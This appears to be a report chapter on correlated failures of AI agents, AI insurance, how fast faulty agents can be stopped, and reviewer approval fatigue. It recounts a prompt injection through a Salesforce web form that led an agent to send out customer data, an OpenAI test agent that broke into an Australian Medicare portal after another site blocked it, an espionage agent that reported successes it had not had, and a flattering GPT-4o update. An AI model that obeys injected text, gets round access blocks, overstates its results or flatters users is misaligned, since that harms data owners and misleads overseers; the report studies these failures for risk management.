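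No shared failure of AI agents is known to have caused a loss anywhere near that size. The closest cases were these:

| Case | What was shared | Who was affected | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | One version of a model | Users of ChatGPT, which had 500 million a week | About 5 days | OpenAI gave none |
| Agentforce flaw, July 2025 | One builder's platform | Customers with a common web form switched on | Unknown | No reported theft |
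| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | One model | All its customers | 18 to 19 days | Some refunds, total unknown |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | A model, a package store and a message board | Hugging Face; about 700 agents took part | About 3 days | Four private code repositories copied, total unknown |

### A bad update, a security flaw and a withdrawn model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users but not how many of them received the update.

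OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this did not help because those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the good results. A builder could make the same mistake with a payments agent by measuring customer satisfaction and not wrong payments, since an agent that approved every invoice without asking questions might score very well.

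Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce platform is for building agents that work with those records. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported that an attacker could type hidden instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it would follow those instructions too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes how the agent could then send customer data to an expired web address that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted sites and that anyone could have bought cheaply.

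Trout and colleagues write that the flaw affected all Agentforce agents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affected only organisations that used the web form, which is more plausible given how the attack worked. Salesforce fixed the flaw for everyone by blocking untrusted addresses and securing the expired one. The episode is evidence that one builder's mistake can expose many customers, but it doesn't show how much such a mistake would cost.

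The third case was caused by a government order, not a software fault. Anthropic began releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only minor, already known weaknesses. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

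The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). McCann puts the interruption at 19 days and adds that customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have to wait longer (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

The effect on a customer depended on the software using the model. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions moved to another Claude model, but sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Requests to Fable 5 from other companies' software failed too. A payments agent set to use only Fable 5 would have stopped.

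The only costs on record are partial refunds. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offered them to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription around the time of the release. The damage was probably small because few firms could have come to depend on the model in three days, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. If the order had covered those too, firms would have needed a backup from another provider, and a foreign one if it had covered every American provider.

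### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Trout and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that failures among interacting agents had not lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. They added that security researchers found most of the documented weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale. The Hugging Face intrusion was more serious than most earlier cases, but Hugging Face shut the agents out within days.

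Two years without a disaster is a short record. If the chance of a disaster is the same every year, those two years rule out only a chance above 78% a year, with 95% confidence.

Until recently, agents also had little opportunity to cause a disaster. In an index that Trout and colleagues include, use of leading AI systems grew by roughly 350% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the most recent year always accounts for more than three quarters of all use so far. Reported incidents grew by only about 100% a year, so reported incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years.

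That is encouraging, but the researchers warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of harm. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more serious. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. A falling rate of small incidents is also weak evidence about shared faults, which can stay hidden for years.

### Similar agents in finance

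Banks can usually absorb one another's losses because most losses affect one bank at a time. Nagaraj and Lee, the Federal Reserve economists who modelled agents running on a shared AI model, argue that a fault in the shared model is only one of the ways such agents threaten this arrangement.

Agents may copy one another, and do so more when markets are under stress. If ten banks' agents stop paying a troubled firm, and every two stoppages lead on average to one more, there will be 20 stoppages in total. If stress makes the agents copy each other more, so that every ten stoppages lead to nine more, there will be 100. This could happen even if the agents used different models.

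A shared AI model is also a more attractive target. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and steals $4,000 from each firm that uses the model. The attacker loses $600,000 if 100 firms use it, but makes $3 million if 1,000 do. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms left to themselves spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to other firms.

Supervisors would need to know how many firms depend on each provider, but Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically. They want public authorities such as the Bank of England to develop formal scenarios of AI catastrophes, with estimated losses. They note that the House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for something similar. These scenarios would at least show which banks and insurers could not survive the failure of a single provider.

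### Why a common cause defeats insurance

An insurer can promise each customer far more than the customer pays because few customers claim in any one year. Accumulation risk is the risk that one event triggers claims under many policies at once.

Suppose an insurer sells each of the 1,000 firms a policy that pays $100,000 if the firm's payments agent causes a loss. Each firm has a 1% chance of a claim per year, so claims average $1 million a year. The insurer wants to be able to pay every claim in all but one year in 250, so it needs capital on top of the premiums that cover average claims. Investors want an 8% annual return on that capital. The table leaves out running costs and profit.

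| | All faults separate | Half the risk from a shared fault | Shared fault excluded from cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-250 year | $1.9 million | $100 million | $1.2 million |
| Capital needed | $0.9 million | $99 million | $0.7 million |
| Yearly return to investors | $72,000 | $7.9 million | $56,000 |
| Premium per firm | $1,072 | $8,920 | $556 |

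The shared fault in the middle column occurs once in 200 years on average, and when it does, all 1,000 firms claim together. It doesn't change the average claims, but it makes the policy more than eight times as expensive. Few firms would pay $8,920 a year for cover that pays out $1,000 a year on average.

Selling more policies lowers the capital needed per policy only if the faults are separate. In that case, it falls from $900 to about $650 with 2,000 customers. With the shared fault, it stays at $99,000 because every new customer claims in the same year as all the others. The insurer could pass some of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. But if the reinsurer covers several insurers whose customers use the same model, it has the same problem on a larger scale.

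The last column shows why an insurer might refuse to cover the shared fault. Excluding it makes the policy cheap but leaves the firm without cover in the year when everyone's agent fails.

A common cause can be legal rather than technical. According to Trout and colleagues, parts of the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts unexpectedly changed how they applied the law.

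### What insurers cover today

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, is the fullest account of this market. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm that also publishes one of the safety standards the report compares. The report discloses the employment, but its claims about how much the economy needs AI insurance deserve more caution than its description of existing policies, which readers can check against insurers' filings.

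As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI but may still pay out for its mistakes. For instance, a firm's policy against professional errors might cover a payment that its agent sent to the wrong supplier. The insurer set the premium without asking about agents, so it doesn't know how many of its customers use one, or how many use the same model.

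Insurers have started to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, a US industry body, issued standard wording that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. These exclusions protect insurers, but a firm that uses an AI agent to make payments may find that no insurer covers the agent when its policy comes up for renewal.

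A few insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest users need 10 to 100 times as much. They still recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because those failures could cause many losses at once.

Such an exclusion is hard to apply. If the agent pays the wrong amount, the model may have misread the invoice, or the builder may have written unclear instructions. To tell which, an investigator might have to rerun the same invoice on the model without the builder's software, which is possible only if someone kept the records. Without those records, the firm and its insurer are likely to end up in court.

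They may also disagree about what counts as one event. Suppose a builder's policy pays up to $10 million per event, after the builder has paid the first $250,000. A fault in its agent costs 1,000 firms $100,000 each, and the builder has to compensate them. If this is one event, the insurer pays $10 million of the $100 million. If each firm's loss is a separate event, the insurer pays nothing, because every loss is below $250,000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

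### A disaster of $100 billion

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion, and virtually none above that. Losses from the CrowdStrike outage were below that threshold. Their worst case is an AI disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage, which they say could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years. In that scenario, insurers would withdraw cover, firms would stop adopting AI, and investors would pull out.

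They compare this with 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded planes and halted construction until the government stepped in. But the comparison supports a much smaller figure than "several trillion". By their own numbers, the attacks caused about $56 billion in direct losses of life and property, and total losses of about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much, in 2026 dollars. The same ratio would turn $100 billion into $270 billion, whereas reaching several trillion would require a ratio of at least 20.

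A higher ratio is possible because much of the economy now depends on confidence in AI. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that AI companies account for about three quarters of the returns since late 2022 on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also note that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the Federal Reserve have identified the investment boom as a risk to growth. But a collapse in AI share prices would hurt the economy whether agents or disappointing profits caused it, so it seems wrong to attribute all of that loss to the disaster. The argument that insurers could make a crisis worse by withdrawing cover is sound, but the estimate in the trillions is speculative.

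### Who could carry the largest losses?

One proposal is for the leading AI developers to cover one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators have had one for decades. After the accident at Three Mile Island, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and operators with good inspections pay lower premiums. Serious incidents have since become much rarer, and Trout and colleagues partly credit this system.

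A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have very few members to share a loss. If there were five of equal size, a $100 billion disaster would cost each $20 billion. They might also all need help at the same time, because their models can have the same weaknesses. The main benefit would probably be that each developer would have a financial reason to inspect the others, and the expertise to do it.

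Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds bring in capital from outside the insurance industry, and the money is already in the trust when the disaster happens. Setting the money aside in advance also makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors would also have to judge the risk of a disaster with much less information than the developers have.

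Above some level of loss, only a government can pay. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of the cost of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI, in which the state could demand security measures and contributions in return for promising to cover the largest losses.

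They do not propose particular amounts. With the amounts used for nuclear accidents, insurers would pay 0.5% of the losses in a $100 billion disaster, developers 13% and taxpayers 86.5%. The insurer and developer layers would have to be much larger for the industry to carry most of the risk it creates.

At a Congressional Internet Caucus event on 13 October, experts discussed compulsory AI insurance modelled on the Act (Keith 2026, *Panel*). They expected insurers to struggle to price it, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities. A compulsory scheme would bring in more premiums, but shared vulnerabilities could still cause many losses at once.

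### Does cover make firms careless?

People who are insured against a loss have less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. The US government's support for terrorism insurance after 2001 seems to have had this effect, according to Trout and colleagues. Many scholars also doubt that cyber insurance has made firms more secure. Insurance against ransom demands can encourage criminals to make them.

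But a firm without insurance may also take too little care, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a builder with $5 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in losses, and a precaution would remove that chance. The precaution would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, but it would save the uninsured builder only $50,000, or 1% of its assets. If the precaution costs $100,000 a year, the builder will not take it.

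Full insurance can make the builder more careful or less, depending on whether the insurer can verify the precaution. If the insurer can verify it and lowers the premium by anything close to $1 million, the builder will pay the $100,000. If the insurer cannot verify it, the premium stays the same, so the builder saves nothing and would refuse even a $20,000 precaution that it would have taken without insurance.

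Insurers have checked risks well in some fields. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists set up a project to study past claims, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project was probably one of several causes.

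The evidence from cyber insurance is harder to interpret. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers safer, but the difference could also be because insurers turn away careless applicants and careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance.

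Agents are harder to check than operating theatres because they change quickly. An agent's builder might pass an inspection in January, switch to a new model in March and give the agent access to larger accounts in June, all under the same one-year policy. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend retesting agents frequently, for example every quarter, and collecting data from model providers on which models customers use and how often their agents take high-impact actions. An insurer could also use those data to see how many of its customers depend on the same model, if the customers and the provider agreed to share them.

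## When do agents act too fast for people to stop them?

Insurance pays for a loss after the event. How large the loss becomes often depends on how long a faulty agent keeps working. Its stopping time runs from the first harmful action until the agent halts, and it has three parts: someone or something detects the problem, a person with the authority decides to act, and the shutdown takes effect. For an agent that makes a steady stream of errors:

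- harm before the stop = actions per minute × share harmful × loss per harmful action × (detection + decision + shutdown)

One of the 1,000 firms is a large retailer whose payments agent makes 10 payments a minute to suppliers. After a bad update, 5% of them go to the wrong account, at €2,000 each, so the firm loses €1,000 a minute. If the firm takes 36 minutes to detect the problem, 7 to decide to stop the agent and 2 to shut it down, the agent runs for 45 minutes and the firm loses about €45,000.

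| Term halved | New value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | €45,000 |
| Payments per minute | 5 | €22,500 |
| Share that go wrong | 2.5% | €22,500 |
| Loss per wrong payment | €1,000 | €22,500 |
| Detection | 18 minutes | €27,000 |
| Decision | 3.5 minutes | €41,500 |
| Shutdown | 1 minute | €44,000 |

A quicker off switch would prevent very little of the loss here, because most of the time passes before anyone detects the fault. This is common with misdirected payments, which trigger no error message. If the firm learns of the fault only when a supplier complains a week later, it has already lost €2.4 million over five eight-hour days, and the other two delays add little to that.

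The table assumes that detection takes the same time however fast the agent works, which is not always true. Suppose an alarm sounds after the eighteenth wrong payment. An agent working at half speed takes 72 minutes to reach that payment instead of 36, but the firm has lost €36,000 either way. Slowing the agent then saves money only during the decision and the shutdown, so the total loss is €40,500, not €22,500.

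Whether an agent acts too fast for people to stop it depends on how much its owner can afford to lose. At €1,000 a minute, a firm that can afford to lose €10,000 has ten minutes for all three steps. If the same update hit 1,000 firms of this size at once, they would lose €1 million a minute, and the builder would first have to work out that the complaints had a single cause. Some actions leave no time to intervene. The deletion at PocketOS took one request and nine seconds, so only a restriction set beforehand could have prevented it.

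### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Automated trading caused this problem in stock markets long before AI agents did. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of automated trading, or about $10 million a minute. The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

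Knight had updated the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to stop this function once an order was filled, and had not retested the function. The new code reused an old switch, which turned the function back on in the eighth server. When 212 customer orders reached that server, it kept sending new orders to the market long after the customers' orders had been filled. It made 4 million trades, which left Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and commitments to deliver $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

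Knight's main difficulty was responding to the fault, not detecting it. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but staff did not generally read messages of that type. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen gave no alarm, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to make the same error.

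The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have triggered almost at once. Knight already had this kind of automatic shutdown for some strategies in another part of the business.

Knight broke a rule that the SEC had adopted in November 2010, which required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset amount of capital. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls met the rule, but they had mostly checked that existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. After the loss, the SEC made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, automatic limits and response to incidents.

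Knight's technicians wanted to understand the fault before they stopped the system, but a firm can often do better by stopping first. If a real fault costs the retailer €1,000 a minute and a pause costs €50 a minute in late fees and staff time, the retailer should halt the agent as soon as the chance of a real fault exceeds 5%. A firm that works out this threshold in advance can decide in seconds.

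### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

No program malfunctioned in the flash crash of May 6, 2010. US share prices were already down about 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

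An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished within 20 minutes.

Such a program sells slowly in a quiet market, which normally protects the price. But volume also rises when nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program increases its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, and those sales can cause more trading. The firm had given its program no instruction about price, so the falling price did not slow its sales.

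In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) stressed that there was no single culprit, because buyers were already scarce before the large sale. He also described how the disruption spread to other markets within minutes as traders exploited price differences between markets.

Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. They began to recover when trading resumed, although nobody can know how far they would have fallen without the pause. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that briefly halt trading when prices swing too far. In June 2010 the SEC approved such a mechanism for individual shares. Exchanges paused trading in an S&P 500 company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced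 these pauses with a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band.

### Several requests a second

Attackers have since used AI agents at a pace people cannot follow. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

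An agent that makes two requests a second will make 600 in the five minutes a defender might take to open an alert. Many of those requests do no harm by themselves, so the count is a better measure of pace than of damage. When humans make so few of the decisions, operators also have few chances to reconsider, though in this campaign they wanted the intrusions to succeed. The agent sometimes reported successes it had not had, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

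Anthropic responded much more slowly than the agent acted. After noticing the activity, the company investigated for about ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. The estimates of the agent's share of the work come from Anthropic alone.

### The Medicare portal

Even a slow agent can lose a lot of money if its errors take a long time to discover. An agent that makes 10 payments a minute for 45 minutes and one that makes two a day for 225 days both make 450 payments, and at the same error rate they lose the same amount. In a case in Australia, a fast intrusion went undiscovered for a very long time.

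On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and it broke in after another agency's site blocked its access to some data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

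| Event (Australian time) | Date | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 days |
| Staff read the email | 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |

The intrusion took about an hour, so reading the logs in August could not have stopped it. During the 88 days, the weakness stayed open to anyone else who found it, and Services Australia could not close it because it did not know it was there. Limits on the agent's internet access might have prevented the intrusion, but they would not have helped anyone discover one that got through. Prompt reporting would have allowed the weakness to be closed sooner, but the agent would still have got in. In *How we will do better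 for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and, separately, for its response.

The delays also had different causes. OpenAI found the incident only when it searched back through billions of test and training runs. It has since added an alarm that sounds if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way during tests. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

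OpenAI chose to wait for the next 29 days. It said it was "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Kwon later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). The email eventually went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

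In November the Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review. Infobae reports that AI companies will have to tell the authorities immediately when a model acts out of control. But the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on the day it recorded the incident, and the agency had taken as long to respond as it actually did, the portal would have gone offline after about 59 days. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 of those days, because OpenAI had not yet recorded the incident.

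Services Australia could close its own website but had no way to stop OpenAI's agent. Similarly, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents do.

### Brakes that do not wait for a person

A brake that works at machine speed can limit the harm before anyone has noticed a fault, if someone has built it in beforehand.

The simplest safeguard is a limit on spending or on the rate of action. A limit on payments to new or recently changed accounts might help the retailer. An overall spending limit would not, because the faulty agent spends the usual amount but sends some of it to the wrong place. Suppose the agent normally makes six payments an hour to new or recently changed accounts, and the fault adds 30. With a limit of ten an hour, the agent would reach the limit in about 17 minutes, and the firm would lose about €17,000 instead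 of €60,000 in that hour. If nobody investigates, the limit resets and the firm loses the same amount in the next hour. The limit also delays legitimate payments on days when many suppliers really do change banks. It would not stop a single payment of €1 million unless the firm also limited the amount.

Limits are based on counts of the agent's actions, whereas a circuit breaker halts the agent when a measurement looks abnormal, such as a jump in the share of invoices that match no order. The main drawback of a breaker is false alarms. One that trips wrongly once in 1,000 minutes would halt the retailer's agent 120 times a year, which would cost €120,000 if each pause lasts 20 minutes. If there is one real fault a year and the breaker cuts its cost from €45,000 to €5,000, the breaker saves only €40,000, and the firm would be better off without it. The breaker would be worth having if staff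 usually took a whole day to notice a fault, since one day's loss is €480,000. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor either overwhelms people or misses failures.

A breaker also fails when it measures the wrong thing. One of Knight's controls limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but most of the damage came from the number of orders. If a builder sets the same breaker for all its customers, a false alarm can stop payments at 1,000 firms at once.

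A delay before irreversible steps lets the agent carry on at full speed while its riskiest actions wait. If the retailer holds every payment to a changed account for 24 hours and notices the fault within 45 minutes, it can cancel all the wrong payments to those accounts. However, suppliers that have changed banks must wait a day for their money, and some urgent payments cannot wait. The delay is also useful only if someone or something checks the payments during it. If the firm relies on complaints from suppliers, which arrive a week later, the money will already have gone. A delay on payments also cannot protect confidential data that the agent has sent in an email.

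Staged release, the practice of updating a few firms first, makes the other firms wait for improvements, including security fixes. The chance that the first group reveals a fault depends on how much work it does. Ten firms that each process 10,000 invoices a year together handle about 400 per working day. If a fault affects one invoice in 10,000, three days of testing have only an 11% chance of revealing it, and the builder would need 75 working days to reach 95%. Knight Capital also released its update in stages, starting on 27 July, but the new type of order did not begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages could hardly have exposed the fault.

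Automatic rollback returns the agent to its previous version when errors rise. The builder has to keep that version working, which may be impossible once the provider has retired the model it ran on. Rollback is the wrong remedy if something other than the update caused the errors, such as a supplier changing the layout of its invoices. Knight's technicians rolled back their update by hand, as an automatic system might have done, but the older code was the dangerous part. Rollback also does not undo past actions, so the firm still has to recover every wrong payment.

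### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent is not always safe. When Knight Capital stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and it didn't know its final loss until it had closed them. An agent moving supplier records to a new system might be stopped after it has deleted the old entries but before it has written the new ones, when ten more seconds would have let it finish.

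Database software avoids half-finished changes by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. A builder can use the same method within one system, but not easily for a bank transfer and a ledger entry, because the bank and the ledger are separate systems. Instead, the agent can record each transfer before making it. After a halt, the next run can then check with the bank whether the money went out before paying again.

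The builder can also let the agent finish the current invoice before it stops. At 10 payments a minute this takes about six seconds, and the expected loss is only €100 (5% of €2,000). If stopping the agent is costly, the firm needs stronger evidence of a fault before it acts. Pausing a payroll agent on payday, for example, might cost €800 a minute in penalties and emergency loans to staff. If a real fault would cost €1,000 a minute, the firm should halt the agent only if it thinks a real fault is more than 80% likely.

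An orderly stop lets the agent finish its current step, which is unsafe if an attacker has taken control of the agent, because that step may be a theft. For that case the firm also needs a stop that cancels the agent's credentials immediately and leaves staff to sort out the half-finished work.

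## Can human reviewers keep up with what agents do?

Many agents work slowly enough for a person to stop them after a mistake, provided the person notices it. Suppose a firm's payments agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one. Checking a day's actions would take about 33 hours, so the firm would need more than four full-time reviewers for one agent. A clerk working alone for eight hours without a break would have about 29 seconds per action.

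Full review can still save money. If a clerk makes 50 such decisions a day, the agent replaces 20 clerks, who cost much more than four or five reviewers. But the number of reviewers has to grow with the agent's output, and few firms buy an agent intending to hire reviewers for it. Reid and colleagues list oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene among the failures to expect when many agents interact.

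Hiring enough reviewers does not keep them alert. If five in 1,000 actions are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval pile up. The best data come from Claude Code, which used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

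A high approval rate does not prove that users aren't paying attention, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. But users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Many users eventually stop reviewing individual steps. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's usage data that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The pattern may also reflect who keeps using the agent,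 since people who distrust it are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Anthropic also tested attention directly, by hiring 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

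By the formula for expected harm, a catch rate of 13.6% means that removing review would raise the harm by only 16%. Real users probably do better, because the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no real consequences. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automated reviewer. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different testers, and those who had reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

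### Automation bias and lost awareness

Early in a session, testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands, which fatigue cannot explain. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a related effect called anchoring, people who see a recommendation before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it. If the payments agent presents an invoice with the note "amount matches order, supplier verified", the clerk may check that the note looks right without ever opening the invoice.

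Experienced developers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some treated passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct. Most never proactively looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did only skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers had split their work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Skipping live monitoring may be sensible on such tasks.

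Carefully reviewing an agent's code is not enough, because its actions can do damage that never appears in the code, for instance when it reads a file of passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Most of the developers reported a lighter workload, though many found supervision mentally demanding.

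The sample was not random, and the answers were self-reported. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. People who misjudge their own speed may also misjudge how closely they read.

Reviewers also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around the decision they are making. A clerk who enters invoices herself knows that a certain supplier bills about $4,000 on the first of the month. If she only approves payments, she is less likely to know this, so a second bill on the fifteenth may not seem odd to her. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about spending "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a very small change, such as a font size, in code the agent had written. Others said that after asking the agent to fix one fault, they had to review everything again because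 it might have changed other parts.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its human operators practise the work, so their skill and awareness decline. This leaves them least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over. For example, an agent in an accounts department might pay 990 ordinary invoices and leave a clerk the ten unusual ones. After two years, she would have lost the practice that helped her spot what was unusual.

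In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because good oversight needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and using AI wears down all three.

The position paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Its evidence is strongest for older kinds of automation, where studies found that people who switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it lose track of the situation and struggle to take over. For modern AI, the paper cites an observational study at several centres that links AI assistance in colonoscopy to a loss of skill among doctors, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising an agent. Other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the first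 result, and weaker connectivity during a task does not show a lasting loss of ability. For coding agents, the paper relies mainly on interviews and developers' own accounts of boredom.

Its central claim, that overseeing agents erodes people's ability to oversee them, is therefore a reasonable inference that nobody has yet tested directly. This caveat applies even more to a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe as a potential risk. Developers often train models on users' approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward confident, skimmable summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful. Each step is plausible, but the paper does not measure the whole loop.

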